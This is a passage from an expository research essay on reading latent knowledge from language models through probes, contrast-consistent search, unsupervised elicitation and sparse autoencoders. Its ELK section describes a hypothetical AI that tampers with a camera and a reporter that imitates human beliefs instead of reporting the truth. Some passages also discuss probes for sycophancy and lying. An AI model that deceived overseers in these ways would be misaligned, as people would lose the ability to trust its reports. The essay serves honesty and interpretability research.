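Two correct answers and four incorrect ones make eight pairs. When the answers are ranked by the model's probability of producing them, "Volvo" beats three of the incorrect answers and "Volvo Buses" beats none, so K is 3/8. The "True" score gets five pairs right, not counting a tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group". The probe gets all eight right, even though it gave the best answer, "Volvo Buses", a score of only 0.465, which means it rated that answer slightly more likely to be wrong than right. The low score doesn't reduce K, because K depends only on the order of the answers.

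### Answers that the models never gave

The full experiment tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2) on about 1,700 questions. Each question asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model, used another language model to grade them, and added the true answer if it was missing.

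The probe beat every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, its K was 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, mainly because Llama was good at judging answers when asked whether they were true, even when it was unlikely to produce them itself. Asking a model whether an answer is true can therefore reveal some of what its usual answers leave out, without examining its internal states.

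For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every incorrect candidate, though the model had never produced it. The share fell to 7.2% when the count also required the model to give the true answer a probability below 1%. An answer with a probability of 0.3% would have about a 5% chance of never appearing in 1,000 attempts, so "never produced" here means only that the answer is very improbable.

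A random ranking would also sometimes put the true answer first. With 20 incorrect candidates, this would happen about 5% of the time, and with 200, about 0.5%. So if the models gave many different wrong answers, luck is unlikely to explain most of the 9%.

The researchers also used the probe to choose among the sampled answers. Its choices were right 23.7% of the time, compared with 21.2% for the models' ordinary answers. When the researchers added the correct answer to the list wherever it was missing, the probe's accuracy rose to 32.0%. Much of the possible improvement therefore depended on the researchers supplying the correct answer.

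This is strong evidence that activations can contain usable information missing from a model's answers. It is much weaker evidence about unnoticed regularities, because people already knew all of these facts. The researchers also trained the probe on about 2,000 questions whose answers they could mark as right or wrong, and no such labels would exist for a pattern nobody has noticed. A probe trained on known facts might still work on unknown ones, but this experiment did not test that. Someone would also have to list the unnoticed pattern as a candidate before any score could rank it first.

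### What an internal score may be picking up

Such a score also may not reflect truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that when a model gives a false answer because of a strong association, its internal processing is almost the same as when it recalls a true one. A remedy that thousands of people wrongly recommend could therefore look like a fact. Gekhman and colleagues took their incorrect candidates mostly from the models' own mistakes, which makes the test demanding, but few people are likely to hold false beliefs about the facts it covers, such as which label released an obscure record.

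Some of what a probe detects may have little to do with the particular model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict, from the question alone, whether a model would answer correctly. Probes trained on a different model's activations did about as well, because the models tended to get the same questions right. Among questions where two models differed, using a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics. In the hidden-knowledge experiment, the probe compared answers to the same question, so it could not have succeeded just by recognising easy questions. But it might have used general signs that an answer was plausible.

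### Why another answer wins

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) studied cases where the first token of the right answer was detectable partway through the network but the model produced a different token. They tested 13 open models with up to 14 billion parameters on 500 factual questions each. In the eight main models, these cases made up between 23% and 43% of failures, depending on which of three detection methods was used. A trained probe found the right token in 27% to 31% of failures, compared with 10% to 15% for a control probe trained on random labels. The three methods agreed on only 10% to 16% of failures, which is a reason for caution in treating any one of them as a measure of what the model knows.

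The outcome depends on the margin M between the right token's score, from which the model computes its probability, and the score of its strongest rival. Ruscio and Thompson split it into two parts:

M = M_baseline + M_context

The baseline part is one token's average advantage over the other across many prompts, and the context part comes from the question at hand. The baseline tends to favour common words, and it favoured the wrong token in 67% to 82% of failures. A rare answer may therefore need stronger evidence to be chosen, which would be a disadvantage for the kind of pattern that people have missed.

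But removing the part of the activations most closely linked to word frequency fixed only 2% to 5% of failures. Raising the right token's support to the level typical of successful answers fixed 83% to 92%, but this requires knowing the right token. Most of the complete answers were still wrong, because a correct first token does not guarantee that the rest is correct.

For some facts, the prompt's layout also determined whether a model answered correctly. Copying activations from the successful attempt into the later part of the failed one corrected the first token in 56% to 89% of these cases, compared with 0% to 12% when the activations came from a different question. The model had encoded the fact, but with the failing prompt, too little of that information reached the point where the model chose its answer.

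### Newer and larger models

Hidden knowledge might have been a weakness of small models only. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test on newer models. It compared what 13 models could recall in different contexts, without examining their activations, which developers keep private. The study took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a model as having encoded a fact if it could supply the fact after reading the passage that led up to it. A model counted as knowing the fact only if it could answer four separate questions about it, two of which reversed the order of the original sentence.

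GPT-5 and Gemini 3, leading models of late 2025, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when they didn't reason in writing first. The gap was larger for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited pages. It could directly recall 63% of the obscure facts it had encoded and 85% of the popular ones.

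The definitions exaggerate these gaps. A model counted as having encoded a fact if it passed either of two tests, but as knowing it only if it answered all four questions correctly. If it had an independent 90% chance of success on each test and question, it would pass at least one of the two tests 99% of the time but answer all four questions correctly only 66% of the time. The definitions alone would then create a gap of about 33 percentage points. The effect of reasoning is harder to explain this way. When models trained to reason did so, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not directly recall, compared with at most 20% of those they had not encoded.

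Calderon and colleagues suggest that a model may be able to state seemingly hidden knowledge when given the right context. For a fact from Wikipedia, the original article provides that context, but no such article exists for a regularity that nobody has noticed. Case reports might partly substitute for one, but a researcher would need some idea of the pattern to know which reports to use.

A model that reasons before answering can also find correct answers that it misses in repeated attempts without reasoning. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested two Gemini 2.5 models and Qwen3-32B with and without reasoning. With up to 100 attempts per question, all three found more correct answers when they reasoned, and Qwen's total nearly doubled on one set of questions. Most of the questions asked for a single fact and didn't require step-by-step work. On that same set,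 even replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with repetitions of "Let me think." raised its first-attempt accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2%, so part of the problem was too little computation before answering.

### Quiet features

A network can also form parts of a solution during training without predicting any better. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on ten tasks with exact answers, such as adding binary numbers. On six of the tasks, the loss barely improved over a wide range of training budgets and then fell steeply. Probes showed that useful intermediate results, which the researchers call quiet features, had appeared in the activations before the loss fell.

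Binary addition shows how a model can learn something that its answers don't reveal. Each digit of the sum depends on the two digits in that column and the carry from the column before. It is 1 if an odd number of these three are 1, and 0 otherwise. A network that computes the carry but does not yet combine it with both digits still has only about an even chance of predicting the result. Its loss on that digit stays near ln 2, or 0.69, until it combines all three.

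Naidu and colleagues checked that the features mattered by removing them from the activations. Removing the carry raised the loss on 16-digit sums from less than a billionth to 0.03, while removing a random component changed almost nothing. On a task of exploring a network of connected points, removing the list of points still to visit raised the loss from 0.001 to 0.13, while removing a random component raised it to 0.005. Removing another feature, which tracked one of the input digits, had no effect on 16-digit sums but a large effect on 32-digit sums.

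The addition networks had very low losses before the researchers removed the carry, so they had already solved the task. The test shows that the finished network uses the carry, but it is weaker evidence of what the feature did while the loss was flat. Many quiet features also faded in the networks with the most training, possibly because those networks had found another way to represent the same thing.

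A language model could similarly have learned that several brand names refer to one drug, and that "food tastes of nothing" can describe a lost sense of smell, without yet connecting the two. It might then be no better than before at predicting loss of smell as a side effect of the drug, even though it had learned much of what it needed. Naidu and colleagues could find such parts because they knew the standard method for each task, so they knew what to look for.

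## Reading knowledge from activations with probes

Gekhman and colleagues needed questions with known answers to train their probe, and nobody has those answers for an unnoticed regularity. Researchers have tried to solve this problem by training probes without labels, or by training them on easy questions and applying them to hard ones.

### How a linear probe works

Suppose researchers want to find out whether a model's activations contain information about which drugs cause drowsiness. They give the model a sentence about each of several hundred drugs, record the activations at the last token, and label each drug using a reference book. They then train a linear probe, which has this formula:

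p = σ(θ · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations and θ is a list of weights, one for each activation. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, sums the results and adds the number b. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the total into a probability. Training adjusts θ and b so that the correct labels get higher probabilities, and leaves the language model unchanged.

A real model has thousands of activations in each layer, but two are enough for an example. If θ is (2, −1) and b is −0.5, a drug with activations (1.0, 0.2) gets a total of 1.3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.79 that the drug causes drowsiness. A drug with activations (0.1, 0.9) gets a total of −1.2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.23. Researchers call θ a direction because the probe measures only how far the activations lie along one line.

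A probe with thousands of weights can fit the labels of a few hundred training examples perfectly by chance, so researchers test it on drugs that were not in its training data. They often measure its performance by AUROC, the probability that it scores a random drug that causes drowsiness above a random drug that doesn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score near 0 means the probe ranks nearly every such pair in the wrong order.

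### Information the model may not use

A probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with drowsiness. Many sedatives have names ending in "-pam", and the activations contain information about spelling, so the probe might work well on new sedatives but fail on a drug with an unusual name.

One control is to test how well a classifier does from the wording alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) applies this to a 2023 result by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found directions in activations that separate true statements from false ones. On most of their datasets, wording alone did little better than guessing, so the probes had picked up something more. Wording may explain more of the result in one transfer test, where Marks and Tegmark trained a probe on statements that one number is larger than another and tested it on statements that one number is smaller. A wording classifier trained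 the same way got every test statement wrong, probably because it had learned that statements beginning with a big number tend to be true. The probe got 7% right on one model and 55% on a larger one, so on the smaller model it may have learned much the same rule.

Another control is a probe with random weights. Some random probes do surprisingly well if the researcher can choose which end of the line counts as "true". Researchers can also train a probe on random labels, as Ruscio and Thompson did, to see how much of a probe's success comes from its flexibility.

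None of these controls tests whether the model uses the information. For that, researchers change the activations and watch the output. If u is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, they can remove everything along it:

h′ = h − (h · u)u

If removing the probe's direction stops the model from predicting drowsiness, and removing a random direction does not, the model probably relied on information along the probe's direction. Probes that classify about equally well can differ a lot on this test. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) compared directions from ordinary probe training with simpler ones, computed by subtracting the average activations for false examples from the average for true ones. The simpler directions had a much larger effect on the models' outputs.

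If someone is looking for an unnoticed side effect, it may not matter whether the model uses the information, as long as the probe's predictions are right. But it matters if they want to claim that the model knows the side effect. A complicated probe could itself combine two premises that the model had stored separately. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the activations, which is one reason researchers prefer it.

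### Two reporters that fit the same labels

The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit, turned the shortage of labels into a general research problem. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system picks a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. Some forecasts look good only because the actions tamper with the camera or swap the diamond for a fake.

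The predictor has to represent the tampering internally to forecast the video correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a "reporter", an extra part that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They would train it on simple scenes that people can label with confidence, and they hope it will then answer correctly about scenes too complicated for people to judge.

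At least two reporters would do perfectly on the simple scenes. The direct translator translates the predictor's information into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and answers accordingly. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video. The two give the same answers in training and differ only when the video fools people. If the labels contain mistakes, the human simulator has a lower training loss because it reproduces them.

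A probe is a very simple reporter and can fail in the same way. Suppose researchers train one on side effects that doctors agree about. It could learn to detect which side effects a drug has, or which ones doctors believe it has. These are the same for the training drugs, but if a drug has a side effect that no doctor has noticed, only a probe that learned to detect actual side effects would help find it.

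Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is correct and honest if it is what the AI considers most probable, and they prove that the two coincide for a sufficiently capable AI with enough information. Even so, rewarding correct answers may not produce an honest AI. Suppose an engineer labels code as correct or faulty and makes no mistakes during training, but would miss some subtler faults. An AI can then do equally well in training by predicting the right label or by predicting the engineer's label. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method that does not distinguish between equally successful AIs may produce the one that imitates the engineer. If the engineer makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that does as well as possible in training will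 imitate the engineer.

The theorem covers only methods that judge an AI by its behaviour. It shows that these methods cannot guarantee honesty, but it doesn't show that they will usually fail. In real training, gradient descent favours some solutions over others that perform equally well, and it might happen to favour the direct translator. Researchers can also look at the AI's internals. *ELK prize results*, the center's account of a contest for solutions, describes a proposal based on pairs of situations that look identical on camera, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. A human simulator would have to give the same answer to both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. However, a dishonest reporter could also earn this reward by basing its answers on some other hidden difference between the two situations.

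### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find a truth direction without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

It starts with yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?" Each question becomes a contrast pair, one text with the answer "Yes" and one with "No". The model reads both, and the researchers record its activations. The most obvious difference within a pair is the last word, so they subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. They then train a linear probe to give each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", by minimising this loss:

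loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to about 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalizes the probe unless at least one of the two is close to 0. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the loss is 0.25, and if both are 0.1, it is 0.65.

Across five models and ten datasets, the new probes answered 71.2% of questions correctly. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after correcting for their bias towards one answer, and a probe trained on the right answers gave 83.7%. The new probes were also about half as sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

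Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with several wrongly answered questions. This reduced the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that the model retained knowledge that its answers didn't reflect. However, the model behaved much the same when the opening questions were answered correctly, so the unusual prompt may have confused it rather than led it to imitate mistakes.

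The method finds a line but doesn't determine which end means "true". The researchers chose the end that gave better accuracy, which takes only one bit of information from the labels, and they also suggest a way to choose without labels. A more serious limit is that the model must compute whether each text is true while processing it. If a model from 1985 had stored the findings on fish oil and on Raynaud's separately and never combined them, its activations on "Fish oil helps Raynaud's patients" might contain nothing for a probe to find.

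### Other features that pass the same test

Many things besides truth are consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can reach the lowest possible loss. Take any such property, for example whether the question has an even number of words, and let g be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Now set

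p⁺ = g and p⁻ = 1 − g

The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so a probe that has learned to count words has zero loss. A second theorem, which uses a slightly corrected version of the loss, shows that any probe can be converted into one that has the same loss but predicts an arbitrary property.

These proofs show that such probes exist, but they don't show that training finds them or that a linear probe can represent them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They asked whether film reviews were positive or negative, and randomly added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. In many training runs, contrast-consistent search had learned to distinguish "Banana" from "Shed"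 perfectly.

They then replaced these words with the opinion of an invented expert called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may not have represented Alice's beliefs, since they could have just detected whether the word in her opinion matched the word in the answer. A third experiment avoids this problem by never stating her opinion on the text being classified. In the examples at the start of the prompt, Alice classified texts by topic and always misclassified the ones about companies because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the probes trained with contrast-consistent search then gave her wrong answer for new texts about companies, while two simpler methods mostly gave the right one.

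One of the simpler methods uses the top principal component, the direction along which the contrast pairs differ most. Burns and colleagues had already found that it scored 70.1%, almost as high as their own method. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods made similar predictions, which suggests that the consistency requirement has little effect and that the probes find whatever feature is most prominent.

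A probe for unnoticed side effects could pick up medical opinion instead of the truth, because medical opinion is about as consistent and a model needs to represent it to predict medical text. Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods to have the same difficulty, since representing the beliefs of many different groups helps a model predict internet text. More consistency requirements would not help much if those beliefs satisfied them too.

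*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove distracting features by grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately before training the probe. This can deal with the words "Banana" and "Shed", but it does not solve the harder problem of distinguishing what the model knows from what it represents someone else as believing.

### Letting the model choose the labels

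A newer method drops the probe and searches for a set of labels that the model itself finds coherent. In internal coherence maximization, which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced, the score for a set of labels is

U = α × Σ log P(label i | text i and all the other labelled texts) − number of contradictions

The first part is high if the model can predict each label after reading the others, which suggests that the labels all follow one concept. The second part penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. α sets the balance between the two parts. The search starts from about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally one that lowers it. The researchers then train the model on the resulting labels.

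The accuracy, in per cent, was much higher than for contrast-consistent search:

| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Internal coherence | Training on people's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting common misconceptions | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

The comparison is a little unfair to the older method, which trains only a small probe and leaves the model unchanged. Still, it is impressive that the newer method nearly matches training on correct labels without using any. Labels that were just as accurate as the ones it found, but with random mistakes, worked less well, so the method seems to find labels that fit the model's own concept of the task.

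One test comes close to showing a regularity that people can't see. Wen and colleagues showed a model pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was more likely to be by the man. Five human annotators were right about 60% of the time. The model reached 80% with labels it had chosen itself, about the same as with the true labels. It had evidently learned cues in the writing that these readers could not use. But the question was already familiar. Researchers had also used these posts for years, and the models' developers do not publish the training text, so Wen and colleagues could not rule out that the model had read some of the answers.

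They also built a task on which the method should fail. They counted any poem that mentioned the sun as better, but told the model only to pick the better poem. The model did no better than guessing, because its idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. The method may also fail to find an unnoticed regularity that the model has learned but does not connect with the question.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why such methods work. The most coherent labels are the ones with the shortest description, given what the model learned in its original training. A coherent set of labels is therefore more likely to reflect a real pattern than an accidental fit to a few examples. But description length also depends on the training text, so the method could favor a widespread medical belief over an exception nobody has written about.

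Prominent features were still a problem in later tests. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested both methods of this kind and methods that train on easy cases, using datasets designed to be difficult in realistic ways. Some datasets contained a distracting feature, some had many more examples of one label than the other, and some included questions without a clear answer. No method did reliably well on all three kinds. The full paper, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), includes a test on political statements. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method gave labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its correctness. The exception was a combination of several probes, but it did not do well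 on all the datasets either.

### Training on easy questions

A probe trained on easy questions that people can label might also work on hard ones. To test this, Mallen and colleagues trained eight language models on each of 12 tasks separately, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Each was trained to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular mistake when it contained the name Bob. On addition, for example, a model prompted with Bob's name accepted a sum as correct only if its first digit was one too high.

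The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. They measured success by the share of the gap that a probe recovered:

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The best probe reached 0.79, about three-quarters of the way from the floor of 0.53 to the ceiling of 0.87. The floor is the average for a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling comes from a probe trained on correct answers with Alice in the prompt.

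| Probe | Trained on | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe on contrast pairs, with labels | Alice's easy questions | 0.75 |
| Difference of averages on contrast pairs, with labels | Alice's easy questions | 0.72 |
| Contrast-consistent search | Alice's easy questions | 0.54 |
| Top principal component | Alice's easy questions | 0.54 |
| Top principal component | All questions | 0.36 |
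| Contrast-consistent search | All questions | 0.15 |

The models still encoded the right answers when they gave Bob's wrong ones, and a probe could usually find the right ones. The main attraction of methods without labels is that they can train on questions nobody can answer, but the last two rows show that including those questions made the methods much worse. They did best on easy questions, which people could have labeled anyway.

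Probes on the middle layers tended to keep tracking the truth when the name changed to Bob, while probes on later layers sometimes switched to tracking the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as on the best layer. They could apply this rule without labels for the hard questions.

This is good evidence that easy-to-hard transfer can work, but the experiment was an easier test than a search for unnoticed regularities would be. The researchers had trained the models on correct answers to hard questions as well as easy ones, so the models had been taught the knowledge the probes looked for. Bob's mistakes also followed crude rules, whereas the considered opinion of a medical profession agrees with the truth in nearly every case and might be much harder for a probe to distinguish from it.

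### How far truth probes transfer

More recent work is mixed on whether a probe trained on one kind of truth works on another. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple factual statements were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind from the fourth layer on. Despite this accuracy, those from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0 on statements containing "not", meaning they rated nearly every true statement as less likely to be true than the false ones. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds.

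*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports tests of probes on Llama 3.3 70B, a fairly large open model. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth, including logical and empirical truth, worked well on the other four. Probes trained on sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's mistake, did not transfer to those five types, and a probe trained on another form of lying scored about 0.28, well below chance. A probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them, so a shared direction exists, but finding it took examples of every type.

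Probes for ordinary truth transferred better to sycophancy, as measured by AUROC, before post-training than after it. This suggests that post-training moves the signals for sycophancy and ordinary truth further apart, which is a reason to try probes on the original text predictor as well as on the finished assistant.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from testing probes on a dataset left out of their training. Each dataset contained a signal for correct answers, but the direction of that signal differed between datasets. Training on three datasets improved accuracy on a fourth by more than 20 percentage points in the main comparisons for Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, and by about 5 points at most for the much older GPT-2 models. A probe meant for unfamiliar questions should therefore be trained on a wide variety of familiar ones. However, all of these datasets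 had known answers, so a probe that tracked what educated people believe would have passed every test.

### When people can ask but not answer

Sometimes people can state the question but don't know the answer. For instance, they could ask which of 1,000 drugs cause loss of smell. Researchers could train a probe on statements about well-understood side effects, apply it to the statement that each drug causes loss of smell, and investigate the drugs with the highest scores.

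Even an imperfect probe could help. Suppose that 20 of the drugs have the side effect, and that the probe does as well as the best one did on the quirky models, with an AUROC of 0.79. If the scores for drugs with and without the side effect follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that wrongly flags 5% of the drugs without it would catch about 6 of the 20 that have it. The probe would flag about 55 drugs, of which about 11% would have the side effect, compared with 2% of the full list. This would give researchers a much better list to check against patient records, though the probe alone would not establish that any drug has the side effect.

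This assumes that the probe tracks side effects and not medical opinion. Researchers could test that with drugs on which doctors later changed their minds. They would take a model whose training text ended before the change, train the probe with labels based only on what doctors believed at the time, and then check how it scores side effects discovered later. The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers on these drugs, so a high score would be evidence for the translator. A low score would be harder to interpret, because the text might not have contained enough evidence, or the model might not have learned from it.

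### When nobody knows what to ask

To find a link between a drug and loss of smell with a probe, someone must first think of the link and write it as a statement for the probe to score.

A computer could write a statement for every combination of drug and symptom, which would make 2 million statements for 2,000 drugs and 1,000 symptoms. Suppose 200 of these were real side effects that nobody had noticed, and the probe was as good as before. A strict cut-off that flagged only 1% of the false statements would still produce about 20,000 false alarms, along with about 24 real side effects. The probe would have to be far more accurate, or a second, independent source of evidence would have to narrow the list. Listing combinations also works only for patterns that people can express in existing words.

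Mallen and colleagues tested a method that people can use without asking a specific question. They recorded the probes' outputs at every layer for Alice's easy questions, then flagged any input whose outputs looked unusual by comparison. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. The method could flag cases where a model is doing something different, but a person would still have to work out what the difference was.

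Methods that don't use labels can find directions that no one specified in advance, but they tend to find the most prominent one, which is unlikely to represent a rare regularity. It might be better to start by splitting the activations into thousands of components, as sparse autoencoders do, and then try to work out what each one responds to.

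## Finding concepts in a model that people have no name for

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits a model's activations into many components, called features, with only a few active at once. Some features might track patterns that people have never described.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Neurons, the units in a network that each output one number, are the obvious parts to examine, but for years they seemed too confusing to interpret. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in its activations. This is possible because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more directions than dimensions if the directions can overlap slightly.

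A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model of that year. For a list of activations x, the strength of feature i is

f_i = max(0, w_i · x + b_i)

The weights w_i and the number b_i are learned in training, and the feature is inactive unless the total is above zero. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up the active features:

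x̂ = c + Σ f_i d_i

Here d_i is the direction of feature i, and c is a list of constants. Training minimises

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ f_i |d_i|

The first term is the error in the reconstructed activations. The second is a penalty for using features, which pushes the autoencoder to use few of them, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose a model has only two activations and c is zero. One feature responds to drug names and has direction (1, 0), and another responds to complaints about food and has direction (0.6, 0.8). A sentence with activations (2.2, 1.6) is exactly the first feature at strength 1 plus the second at strength 2. With λ at 0.1, using both features gives a loss of 0.3. Using the second alone would give a higher loss, because it would leave an error of at least 0.64.

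The three autoencoders had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. The rebuilt activations missed up to 35% of the variation in the originals, so the features left out some of what the model computed at that layer.

To interpret a feature, researchers read the passages that activate it most and write a description. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate from 0 to 3 how well passages that activated the feature matched its description. They also changed features to see how the output changed. One feature responded to computer code that adds numbers, even when a function did so only by calling another function. When the researchers artificially activated this feature while the model read code that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3, the sum of the two numbers.

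These tests work well for concepts that people can describe, but they could miss concepts that have no name. If a feature tracks a real but unnamed pattern, its description will probably be wrong, so the feature will get low ratings and look like noise.

### Why rare concepts go missing

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in the largest autoencoder. The model had encoded the other boroughs too, but the autoencoder had no separate features for them.

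Frequency explains much of the difference. Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name appeared in text like that used to train the autoencoders. The autoencoders nearly always had a feature for common elements and usually lacked one for rare elements. The odds of a concept having a feature were even when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live features (those that became active at least once in a large sample). The largest autoencoder had about 12 million live features, so its even-odds frequency was slightly below one in 12 million.

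By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs an autoencoder with about a billion live features. The pattern from the earlier reading example, which occurs once in 10 billion tokens, would need about 10 billion, roughly 800 times as many as the largest autoencoder had. Training data would probably have to grow in proportion. These estimates extrapolate a long way from concepts with short, unambiguous names, whose frequency can be estimated by counting the name in text. An unnoticed regularity has no name, so its frequency can't be estimated this way.

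The bias towards common concepts follows from the loss. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, explain it with a theory much like the quantization model of how networks learn skills. Suppose that each time a concept occurs, the autoencoder loses 1 if it has no feature for it and λ if it has one. For a concept with frequency p, adding a feature saves an average of

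p × (1 − λ)

An autoencoder with room for N features therefore does best by choosing the N most common concepts.

A common concept can also take up more than one feature. Some concepts vary continuously, like positions on a circle, and an autoencoder can keep lowering its loss by using more features to divide the circle into smaller arcs. If such a concept occurs on one token in ten, and another feature would cut the error on it by a thousandth, that feature reduces the average error by 0.0001 per token. A perfect feature for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens reduces it by at most a hundred-thousandth of that. In one simulation with a single concept of this kind, an autoencoder with 100 million features found only 3 million different concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath could not determine whether real autoencoders behave this way. On some artificial shapes, extra features soon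 stopped helping, which would leave more features for rare concepts.

A model may contain information about a concept even if no single feature represents it. For example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. A rare side effect might similarly appear as an unusual combination of common features, though someone would have to find that combination among an enormous number of others.

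Researchers could also make the pattern more common in the training data by training the autoencoder on a narrower collection. If case reports make up one token in 10,000 of a corpus and contain every instance of the pattern, then within them it occurs once in a million tokens instead of once in 10 billion, which is often enough for existing autoencoders to learn it. But researchers would have to guess where the pattern is to choose case reports, and the method would help much less with a pattern spread over many kinds of text.

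### Reading neurons directly

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on neurons too early. He estimates that about 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job when their positive and negative outputs are counted separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He describes the audits behind these estimates as preliminary and says the figures depend on how much weight to give weak activations and on what counts as one job.

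Cammarata thinks most neurons that appear to mix concepts came to detect related things during training. One neuron that detected the letter pair "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that pair. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he now believes the neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape found in both.

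If he is right, researchers thought the neuron detected two familiar but unrelated categories when it detected a single feature, the V shape, that they had not recognised. People looking for unnamed concepts could make the same mistake. A neuron that responded to case reports about three apparently unrelated drugs could look arbitrary until someone found what the drugs shared.

Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied a newer Qwen model that uses only some groups of its neurons on each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in those groups raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote descriptions of neurons, which another model used to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. Its predictions were 95% accurate when the alternative was random text.

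We can learn little about rare patterns from these results, because a model could lose thousands of them without its average loss rising by more than 2.9%. Some of these patterns may be in the weak activations that Tigges and colleagues switched off.

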